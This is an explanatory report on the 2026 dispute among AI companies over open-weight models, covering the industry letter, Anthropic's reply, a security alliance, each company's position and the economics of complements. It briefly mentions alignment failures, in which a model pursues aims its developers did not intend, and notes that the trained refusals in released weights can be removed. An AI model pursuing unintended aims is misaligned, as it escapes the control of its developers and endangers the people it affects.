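# Why frontier AI companies disagree about open-weight models

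## What open-weight release is and what a company can support

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Most of the best-known AI products use closed, or proprietary, models, whose developers keep the weights private. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sell access to their strongest models without releasing the weights.

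AI companies disagree about whether the weights of powerful models should be free to download, and about what governments should do when they are. Companies that sell closed models also differ among themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google signed an industry letter in defence of open weights, and Anthropic did not.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with random values and adjusts them repeatedly so that the model gets better at predicting text, and then at answering questions and carrying out tasks. The final weights and the architecture (a much shorter description of how the numbers combine) are enough to run the model, so anyone who copies them has the product and doesn't need the training data or the data centre where it was trained.

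The file can be enormous. Muse Spark Open, which Facebook's owner Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion weights. It uses only 42 billion of them for each token, the word fragment in which models read and write, which reduces the amount of calculation, but all 816 billion have to be in memory. At one byte each, they take up 816 gigabytes. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a home setup of two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. People without such hardware can rent the model from a hosting company, and seven platforms carried it on the day of its release. A customer who dislikes one host can move to another and keep the same model.

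The customer of a closed model has no such option and can only send text to the developer's servers, through an app or an API (a channel by which one program calls another), and get text back. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, likens this to renting a car without being allowed to examine the engine. Someone who holds the weights can examine the model and also change it. A hospital could run the model on its own computers so that no patient record leaves the building. A software company could train it further on its own code. Both could keep using the model after the developer dropped it or changed its prices. When it released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December, Amazon (2026) said its customers wanted weights for this kind of control.

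The developer gives up a good deal in exchange, most of it permanently. It cannot recall the model or see what people do with it. On a closed service, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and also runs software that screens inputs and outputs, keeps logs and shuts down abusive accounts. Publishing the weights leaves only the trained refusals, which a person who holds the weights can remove with further training. This is presumably why Meta put Muse Spark Open through additional safety training before releasing it. If a developer finds a flaw later, it can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one.

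Both camps accept these facts but disagree about what should follow from them. The July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts on its website, concedes that released weights are out of the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. In a statement Anthropic published three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open weights and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

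Lost payment is the only loss from releasing weights that a developer can partly recover, and it can do so through the licence. The developer of a closed model earns money each time someone uses it, while anyone who downloads a model pays only for hardware and electricity. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes permissive licences, which let anyone use, modify and resell the model, from custom licences, which attach conditions. Hosting businesses above a $20 million threshold need a separate agreement with the developer to host Muse Spark Open or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Ergo's licence restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026), although Amazon markets the model as fully open-weight. The restriction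 does not apply to companies that only run Ergo for their own work.

The value of such terms is unclear, and Lambert cautions that courts have not tested many of them. A licence is also much easier to enforce against a hosting company with a registered address than against an anonymous downloader, so a company can use one to recover some revenue but not control of the model.

### Open weights, open source and distillation

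People often call open-weight models "open source", as do the companies in this debate, but the terms are not equivalent. In Lambert's usage, an open-source model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights, so that outsiders can study how it was made and try to reproduce it. Olmo 3, from the American research institute Ai2, meets that standard. Muse Spark Open is only open-weight, so people who download it can change how it behaves but cannot inspect its training data.

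Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because the chip maker publishes much but not all of the data behind them. Full openness is rare among prominent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition.

The distinction matters because the July letter rests much of its case on the history of open-source software. A programmer can read source code line by line and see what it does, but nobody can read 816 billion weights that way. Outsiders can still learn a lot from weights by running experiments on the model and examining its internal workings, but they learn less than they would from inspecting an operating system's source code.

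Distillation, a separate practice that comes up in the same arguments, means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes much less computing power than training from scratch and does not require the strong model's weights, so a company can distil a closed model with the same access as any paying customer.

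### Four things that pass for support

A company that says it supports open weights may mean any of four things:

1. It opposes a legal ban on open-weight models.
2. It releases a model weaker than the ones it sells.
3. It releases its best model.
4. It contributes models or research to a shared security effort.

These differ greatly in what they cost, and a company can do one without owing anybody the others.

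Opposing a ban is the least demanding form of support, and nearly every company does it. The proposal that set off the July argument was fairly narrow, at least as Amodei described the reports: some US officials were considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. A law against publishing weights at all would go much further. The letter asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", a phrase broad enough to cover both measures. Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

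There are also many possible policies between a ban and no rules. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports that in November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended restricting new uses of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive settings such as critical infrastructure, unless independently evaluated safeguards were in place. A company could support either measure and still truthfully say that it opposes a ban, so we learn very little about a company from that statement alone.

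Releasing a weaker model costs more, because the company gives away something that was expensive to build. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss. The larger, released under a permissive licence, performed about as well as o4-mini, one of the smaller reasoning models OpenAI was selling at the time, according to TechTarget's *Belatedly, OpenAI releases two new open weight models*. Google does it with its Gemma models, which by its count have more than 300 million downloads. Meta did it in October 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). On a Monday it announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it said rivalled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and that Thursday it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Customers can still get Meta's newest frontier models only through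 Meta.

A company that releases its best model has no stronger model in reserve. Any hosting firm that accepts the licence can offer the flagship and try to undercut the developer's own price. Moonshot did this on 4 November 2026, when it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks it as the strongest open-weight model available a month later. Outsiders can't be sure that a released model is a company's best, because they can only compare what the company publishes with what it sells. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

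A company can also contribute to a shared security effort without publishing the weights of any model. Three days after the date of the July letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 30 companies that develops and shares open tools for AI safety and cybersecurity. Nvidia contributed a framework for monitoring AI agents, Microsoft contributed tools in which several agents hunt for software bugs, and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for downloading models, contributed a safer file format for storing them. Shivam points out that OpenAI and Google backed the letter but did not join the alliance. The difference matters because joining the alliance commits a company to doing something itself, whereas the letter's requests are directed at governments.

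OpenAI signed the letter and has released the weights of gpt-oss, but it has not published the weights of its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. It sells access to that model, which one of its researchers, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, advertised at $20 a month. These choices are consistent with the letter, though some readers will find them hypocritical. The signatories ask that the law leave developers free to release weights, and they do not promise to publish any themselves. A restaurant can likewise oppose a law against printing recipes and still keep its own sauce secret. OpenAI would contradict itself only if it held that every developer ought to publish its best model, a claim that does not appear in the letter. It is still fair to ask whether OpenAI's motives are self-serving.

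### How the main developers earn money and what they release

A company's motives are hard to discuss without knowing how it makes money. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Meta and Google can pay for models out of advertising revenue, while other laboratories depend on subscriptions and the margin they earn from API access. OpenAI and Anthropic fit the second description.

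Cloud companies are in a different position because they can charge for running models that others give away. Amazon's Bedrock service charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo. It also rents out open-weight models from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, three Chinese developers whose models compete with Amazon's own. Microsoft put gpt-oss on its Azure cloud when OpenAI released it, according to Microsoft's *OpenAI’s open‑source model*. Nvidia sells the chips that many of these models run on, whoever developed the models.

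In early December 2026 the main developers stood as follows.

| Company | Main sources of income | Current models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and API access | Open: gpt-oss. Closed: GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google | Advertising, with a cloud business | Open: Gemma 4. Closed: Gemini |
| Anthropic | API access and subscriptions | Open: no Claude model. Closed: Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Meta | Advertising | Open: Muse Spark Open. Closed: Wonder and Wonder Full |
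| Microsoft | Software and cloud services | Open: the small Phi models. Also offers gpt-oss and Muse Spark Open through its cloud |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud services | Open: Ergo, with a limit on resale. Closed: Nova |
| Nvidia | Chips | Open: Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Moonshot | Paid access to Kimi, and agreements with large hosting firms | Open: Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud services | Open: many Qwen models, such as Qwen3.5. Closed: the larger Max models |

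## The July 2026 letter and where each company stood

The dispute began with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI released through its own apps and API on 16 July 2026. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text in general, at roughly 40% lower cost.

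Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts K3's overall performance behind that of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, the American and British government institutes that test AI models found its cyber capabilities well below those of other frontier models. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, took their assessment to mean a lag of about six months. Still, a company that mostly wanted websites built had little reason to pay extra for stronger cyber capabilities.

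### Reports of a ban

On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived efforts inside the US government to keep American companies away from Chinese open-weight models. Officials had considered several measures in 2025. The Commerce Department looked at putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have barred American access to them without a licence, and it circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-weight models. Security agencies considered a public warning. The White House considered an order allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who favoured light regulation stopped all of these measures, but some of those officials had since left.

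Although none of these measures is an outright ban, the liability order would probably have worked like one, because few hosting companies would vouch for a model whose training they had not seen.

AI companies also had a recent reason to take such reports seriously. In June, export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* recounts. A government willing to do that to closed American models might well do something similar to an open Chinese model.

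In the week of the letter, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when Chinese companies crossed the line into theft. Kratsios also defended ordinary distillation as a vital part of open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described the two statements together as a way to act against particular Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general.

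A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation" and said nobody had seriously discussed a blanket ban. The Axios report is compatible with this because it described narrower measures. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* likewise describes sanctions and trade bans that the administration considered and set aside for the time being.

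### The startups' letter

Young companies had the most immediate stake because many build their products on cheap Chinese models. In the weeks after K3's release, nearly 200 companies wrote to Trump, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick through a new group, the Little Tech Association. The companies included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton.

They argued that a ban would not stop Chinese models from spreading and would only push American founders into buying from Anthropic or OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. The group asked for targeted safeguards, and its executive director, Harry Godfrey, wanted "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". According to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*, the letter tied American leadership to both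 first-rate American open-weight models and continued access to open models already available worldwide.

One member, Suhail Doshi of the startup Particle, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die". Doshi had an interest in the outcome, and some of those companies could presumably have switched models at a cost. His prediction was more plausible in July than it would be now, because Meta and Amazon had not yet released Muse Spark Open and Ergo, and Axios then described powerful American alternatives as limited at best.

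### From 25 signatories to more than 270

"Open Weights and American AI Leadership" came out on 24 July. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, shared it in his first post on X. The original version, which Nvidia hosts, lists 25 names, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the French developer Mistral. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic are not on the list.

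Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter doesn't mention China or Moonshot. It presents open weights as a way for America to lead, which was probably more persuasive in Washington than a defence of Chinese software. But China's leader, Xi Jinping, was promoting open AI in Shanghai in much the same terms, which Fortune (2026) called a genuine problem for the coalition's message.

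OpenAI signed next, on 24 or 25 July. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta* lists OpenAI as a signatory but notes that Google was still missing. Google had joined by Saturday 25 July, when Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, endorsed the letter on X. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote that he was "very happy to support this on behalf of Google". According to Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry rallies around open models. Is it more than talk?*, the list doubled to 50 names within a day and included both companies.

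The one-day delay is weak evidence that OpenAI and Google were reluctant, since a company missing from a list of 25 may not have answered yet. Some coverage nonetheless says that they initially abstained.

Amazon had joined by 28 July, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026), which notes that Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235 companies on 2 August, and Microsoft put it at more than 270 companies and organisations the next day.

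Reports differ on whether Elon Musk's AI business signed. Microsoft's list includes SpaceX but not xAI, which originally developed the Grok models. Grok now belongs to SpaceXAI, so SpaceX's signature probably covers it. Anthropic is not on the list.

### What the signatories argued

The signatories begin with open-source software, which they say now supports most of the internet and runs in American military and research systems. They want AI to spread through the economy in the same way, and they think the country's leadership will depend more on that spread than on any one frontier model. They argue for open weights on grounds of access, competition, customer control and security, and they also defend distillation.

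The signatories argue that a startup, university or public body can build on an advanced open-weight model without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. They picture customers using frontier models for the hardest problems and smaller specialised models for the rest. A company such as OpenAI could still sell its best model under that arrangement, which may have made the letter easier for it to sign.

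When many companies can adapt and run the same model, the signatories expect more competition not only among model developers but also among sellers of cloud computing, chips and applications. They expect this to lower prices but give no figures. They could have cited evidence such as K3's price, but that would have meant bringing up China.

The letter's claim about customer control is mostly about lock-in. An organisation that has spent years adapting a model to its work wants to be sure it won't lose that investment when a supplier changes its terms. Of the letter's claims, this one follows most directly from the nature of open weights, because a customer can keep its own copy of them.

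On security, the signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but they still oppose a ban. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength to detect and rehearse attacks. Closed models can also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot see, and if a few companies supply everybody, a breach at one of them affects many customers. Open models let many more researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

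This reasoning supports giving defenders capable models, but not necessarily making the weights public, since a closed developer could also give vetted defenders special access. The signatories would answer that such access depends on the developer's permission. They could point to the breach of Hugging Face that month, when closed models refused to help investigate.

Willison singled out the letter's treatment of distillation as its one surprise. The signatories call distillation a widely used technique for improving and checking models, and ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They write that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but one for targeted legal and commercial measures. They don't say which efforts are unlawful. A company that breaks a supplier's terms of service may face a lawsuit without having committed a crime,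 and it's unclear whether "unlawful" covers such cases. That ambiguity also let companies on both sides of the distillation dispute sign the letter.

The signatories' requests to government are fairly modest. They want more computing power for startups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature" restrictions. They never define when a restriction would stop being premature, though they favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

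### Amodei's reply

Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply on Monday 27 July. In it, he rejects a ban and sets out what he would do instead. He writes that his greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or deeply repress its own people. This danger is the same whether or not the model has open weights. The worst case may be a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

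His second fear covers misuse, especially for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and alignment problems, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Here he does think open weights can be riskier than closed ones. But he argues that barring American businesses from using them would achieve nothing, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning such attacks. He adds that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he says has never been his goal.

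That is a good argument against the ban on use discussed in July. It doesn't apply to a law against publishing dangerous weights, because that law would apply to the developer before any attacker had the file. Amodei's wording leaves room for something like this. He rules out a ban on open-weight models "as a category", and he wants testing to show which models are dangerous.

Amodei proposes action on chips, distillation and safety testing. On chips, he would stop sales of powerful processors and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. China makes few advanced chips, and models tend to improve predictably with the computing power used to train them, a pattern known as scaling laws. He concludes from this that China cannot overtake the United States without American chips. He sees chip restrictions as the most direct protection against his first fear and an indirect protection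 against his second, because they also slow the training of models that American law cannot reach.

The Next Web reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on Nvidia servers it was not allowed to have, and that Moonshot had not responded. If the accusation is right, it supports Amodei's call for stricter enforcement, but it also means that the existing controls did not stop a Chinese developer from coming close to the frontier.

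Distillation matters to Amodei because it lets a developer get more out of the chips it has. He thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not past them. Shivam describes an accusation that shows the scale Amodei has in mind. Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee in June that people it linked to Alibaba had opened about 25,000 fake accounts and used them to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks. Alibaba rejected the accusation. The figures work out to about 27 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy honest customer might make, so a company trying to stop this has to spot the pattern across accounts.

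Amodei's testing proposal is the most relevant to open weights. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks testing would have to be global to work, and that even China might join because it also has reason to fear biological weapons. He also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as one promising way to make open-weight models safer.

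The reply leaves out what happens to a model that fails. Anthropic had addressed this about six weeks earlier, when it proposed giving the government standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, Axios reports. Such a rule would apply equally to open and closed models, but open releases would have more trouble meeting it. A closed developer whose model fails can add monitoring and filters to its service and try again, while an open developer has to make the weights themselves safe, even after strangers retrain them. People who want every capable model available for download can reasonably see this as a ban on some of them. Amodei could reply that tests should catch models that become dangerous once someone removes their refusals.

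### Where the two texts meet and part

The letter and Amodei's reply have more in common than the coverage of Anthropic's absence suggested. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, "at least for some use cases", strengthen competition. He also endorses the letter's call for targeted measures on distillation, although the signatories mainly want to protect the technique and he mainly wants to stop its covert use on an industrial scale. Kratsios's distinction between legitimate and covert distillation would satisfy both sides.

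The open disagreement is about security. Amodei rejects the claims that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the reverse is at least as likely. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped Covid-19 vaccines into use.

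His "necessarily" is a little unfair to the signatories, who do not use the word. They write that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But they state flatly that open models broaden defensive capability. They discuss only cyberattacks, not biological weapons, so they do not answer his strongest example.

The signatories and Amodei also differ, less visibly, over timing. Both support evaluation, but the signatories want protections to follow from demonstrated harm, while Amodei wants models tested before release. Waiting for evidence of harm may be tolerable for an ordinary software flaw, but it is a poor rule for a pandemic, particularly when nobody can withdraw the model that helped cause it. However, a testing regime can block useful models over harms that would never have happened, and the signatories would bear much of that burden.

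Amodei puts export controls on chips first, while the letter's signatories do not mention them. Nvidia, which led the campaign for the letter, sells these chips. Leaving out export controls also let companies with different views on them sign the same letter.

Neither Amodei nor the signatories say how capable a model must be before its weights are too dangerous to publish, or who should pay if a released model helps cause a disaster. They also don't propose any response to K3 itself. Moonshot published K3's weights, a 1.56-terabyte download according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, on the day of Amodei's reply. After that, the US government could still punish Moonshot or restrict American companies, but it could not get the weights back.

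When Google's Hassabis endorsed the letter, he also called for responsible standards for both open and proprietary systems, according to a report carried by Webull. This is close to Amodei's view in general terms, though Hassabis did not say whether such standards should be mandatory. Signing therefore did not mean a company opposed regulation. Anthropic could have signed with a similar caveat, but it chose to publish its disagreements instead.

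### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on the same Monday. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* reports that two existing open-source security efforts, one run by the Linux Foundation, back the alliance. The members believe an AI agent's safety depends not only on its weights but also on its identity, its permissions to use other programs, the software that directs its work, and the logs of what it did. If those other parts are open, many defenders can check them, even when the model is closed.

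Among the contributions, Hewlett Packard Enterprise is working on a standard that lets one program verify an agent's identity before granting it access. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat offer digitally signed software patches, so users can tell whether somebody has tampered with an update. SpaceXAI published the code of Grok Build, a coding agent, and said it planned to release the weights of the Grok models. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes the plan but gives no date and does not indicate whether it includes the strongest Grok model.

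Nvidia also used the alliance's announcement to ask regulators to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and warned that blanket restrictions on open frontier systems would weaken defence. It said the world needs both closed and open models, so a company that sells closed models could join without arguing against its own business, as Amazon did on 4 August.

By that date the alliance had more than 120 members, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. A working group was drafting guidelines for sharing reports of AI security incidents. Under the proposal, companies would report incidents and near misses confidentially, the people affected would be told, and the group would publish advice on recurring failures. If companies use the reporting system, it could matter more than the donated software, because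 companies seldom volunteer their near misses.

Membership alone is weak evidence of how much a company does. Nvidia's launch announcement describes contributions from only six partners besides Nvidia, and the August announcement adds more than a dozen others. Some of the tools, such as Hugging Face's file format for weights, were public before the alliance existed.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta did not join the group. Meta's absence attracted less notice, even though it was one of the letter's original 25 signatories. None of the four appears on the longer partner list that Nvidia later published. The list does include Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, which contributed an automated system for finding software flaws. The four companies' reasons are not clear. Their absence does not necessarily mean they are indifferent to security, since a company may share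 security research elsewhere or may not want to join a group that a major supplier leads and that lobbies for a particular policy.

### Positions by company

The table sorts the main developers by the four kinds of support described earlier, counting the alliance as the shared security effort. Signatures and membership are as of August 2026, and model releases are as of early December. Amazon's Ergo could go in either of the middle columns, because the company also sells closed Nova models and it is unclear whether Ergo or a Nova model is its best. The two Chinese developers did not sign the letter, but it addressed American policy, so we cannot infer their views on a ban from this.

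| Company | Opposes a ban | Releases a weaker model | Releases its best model | Contributes to the alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes; signed by 25 July | gpt-oss | No | No |
| Google | Yes; signed by 25 July | Gemma 4 | No | Only through Wiz |
| Anthropic | Yes, by its own statement; did not sign | No | No | No |
| Meta | Yes; signed at launch | Muse Spark Open | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes; signed at launch | Phi | No | Yes |
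| Amazon | Yes; signed by 28 July | Possibly Ergo | Possibly Ergo | Yes, from 4 August |
| Nvidia | Yes; signed at launch | Smaller Nemotron models | Apparently, Nemotron 3 Ultra | Yes; founded it |
| SpaceX | Yes; signed by 3 August | Said in July that it would release Grok weights | Not specified | Yes, as SpaceXAI |
| Moonshot | Did not sign | Earlier Kimi models | Kimi K3.1 Pro | No |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | Qwen3.5 | No | No |

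## Why companies that sell closed models may support open ones

How a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. This works for a chip maker like Nvidia, but less well for OpenAI and Google, which signed the July letter while selling closed models. An old idea from microeconomics explains Nvidia's position and part of Google's. OpenAI's position is harder to explain, and the explanation depends largely on how little the company gave up by signing.

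### Complements

Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people want more of the other. The programmer Joel Spolsky used this idea in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002) to explain why large companies were paying programmers to write software and then giving it away. IBM, for instance, was becoming a consulting business, and companies have more money for consultants when the software is free. Spolsky's rule was that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". To commoditise a product is to bring in so many interchangeable suppliers that its price falls towards cost.

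AI models and the computing power that runs them are complements, so a company that sells computing can benefit when a model is free.

Suppose the number of units of an AI service that people buy is 200 minus the total price per unit. Each unit needs a model, for which one company charges 60, and compute, which costs another company 20 to supply. If the compute seller charges p, customers pay p + 60 and buy 140 − p units. The compute seller's profit is (p − 20) × (140 − p), which is highest when p is 80, halfway between 20 and 140. Customers then pay 140 in total and buy 60 units, so the compute seller makes 60 on each and earns 3,600. The model seller also takes in 3,600.

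Then somebody releases an equally good model for free. Customers now pay only for compute, and at a price of p they buy 200 − p units. The compute seller's profit is highest at a price of 110, halfway between its unit cost of 20 and the price of 200 at which nobody buys. It sells 90 units at a profit of 90 each, for a total of 8,100.

| | Model costs 60 | Model is free |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute | 80 | 110 |
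| Total price to the customer | 140 | 110 |
| Units sold | 60 | 90 |
| Compute seller's profit | 3,600 | 8,100 |
| Model seller's revenue | 3,600 | 0 |

Customers pay less in total even though compute has become more expensive. The compute seller gains 4,500, so it could fund the free model itself and still profit if the model cost less than that to develop.

The result depends on the compute seller having no close competitor. If ten companies sold identical compute, they would undercut each other until the price was near 20, and a free model would earn them almost nothing. The gain goes to whoever sells the part that is still scarce. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, finds the same pattern in the history of open-source software. Free web-server programs helped create the commercial internet, and companies then charged its users for the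 databases and cloud computing they needed.

### Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Nvidia comes closest to the compute seller in the example. Shepard notes that open models could spread AI use around the world and so raise chip sales. Nvidia also has a reason that the example leaves out. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are big customers of Nvidia but want to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips. Nextword's *Why Nvidia and Microsoft hate Anthropic* argues that Nvidia can keep its prices up when it sells to ten thousand companies that each run an open model, but not when it sells to two expert buyers with their own chip designs.

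Siegler observes in *Thoughts on "Open" Models* that Nvidia has not opened CUDA, the software that ties many AI programs to its chips. This fits Spolsky's rule, which is about making other people's products cheap.

Investors have not always thought free models were good for Nvidia. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained to reason through problems step by step, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January. The example assumes that each unit of service always needs the same amount of compute, but DeepSeek said it had trained its models for very little money, so investors feared that the whole industry would need fewer chips. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue instead rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, and he attributes the rise to people using far more AI as it became cheaper.

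*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that explanation. The researchers studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models. They estimated that when a provider cuts a model's price by 10%, use of the model through that provider rises by only a little more than 10%, so spending stays roughly the same. This is a short-run estimate, and people may find new uses for cheap AI over several years. But on this evidence, much of Nvidia's growth probably comes from AI agents and other demanding new products, and less from falling prices.

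Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has been urging companies to build systems that let them swap one AI model for another. MBI Deep Dives' *Defending the Enterprise Castle from the Model Layer* interprets this as commoditising a complement, because if models are interchangeable, more of the customer's money goes to the infrastructure underneath, which Microsoft sells. Microsoft also competes directly with AI developers. Nextword counts every licence for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, as a potential lost sale for Microsoft's Copilot.

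But Microsoft owns around a quarter of OpenAI, by Siegler's account, and a minority stake in Anthropic. Amazon has also invested in both. It seems odd for a company to help make its own investments less valuable.

In the example, though, a compute seller that owned a quarter of the model seller would still earn more if the model were free. It would earn 3,600 plus 900 when the model costs 60, compared with 8,100 when the model is free. Losing customers to other clouds is a bigger danger. In 2025 Microsoft's cloud served OpenAI's models while Amazon's and Google's served Anthropic's, so a customer who wanted a particular closed model had few places to buy it. By contrast, Demirer and colleagues found some open models on sale from more than 20 providers. If a free model raised total compute profits to 8,100 but let customers pick their cloud, the part-owner would have to keep about 56% of the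 business to match its earlier 4,500. It would need a larger share if the clouds cut prices.

Amazon benefits when customers run models on its computers, whether they choose Ergo, Claude or a Chinese model. Its limit on reselling Ergo is consistent with that interest, because the limit leaves Amazon much of the paid hosting. Amazon also invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which then named Amazon's cloud its main partner for training models.

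The idea fits Meta least well. Meta sells advertising beside things people read and watch, so free AI models may help it if they make posts and adverts cheaper to produce. Spolsky made a similar argument about AOL Time Warner, an entertainment company that paid for the development of a free web browser, and admitted that it was "a little bit tortured". The argument about Meta has the same weakness, because Meta could use its own models to produce posts and adverts without publishing them. Its advertising revenue means it can afford to give a model away, but doesn't give it a reason to. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) cites an explanation from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that open releases would win the company market share and build an ecosystem around it. That is a good motive for a company trying to catch up, and Meta's policy has changed with its competitive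 position.

### Five reasons, tested on OpenAI and Google

Google has some of the same interests as Microsoft and Amazon, including a cloud business and a stake in Anthropic. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* suggests that Google will probably be fine whether open or closed models win, and that it might one day serve search adverts more cheaply with open ones.

OpenAI has no second business on that scale. Besides the model itself, its customers pay for the software around it, such as the coding agent Codex, and for fast servers and a supplier they can hold to a contract. Taboga stresses that a company gives away none of these when it publishes weights. Even so, free models threaten OpenAI's main product in a way they do not threaten search advertising.

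People have suggested various reasons why a company that sells closed models might still support open weights. Some are reasons to publish a model and others are reasons to sign a letter, and a reason that explains one of these actions well can fail to explain the other.

*How should AI be priced?* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics, summarises work by the economist Alex Smolin and two co-authors on how a closed seller should respond to a cheap open rival. Customers with low-value tasks leave for the free model, while the seller keeps those with high-value tasks and should cut prices for those in between. Since the low-value customers are leaving anyway, the seller loses little by giving them a weaker model of its own for free.

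Customers seem to divide roughly this way. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly use models close to the frontier, while people use much less capable ones for translation and role-play. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that people used closed models for high-value work and open models for large volumes of lower-value work.

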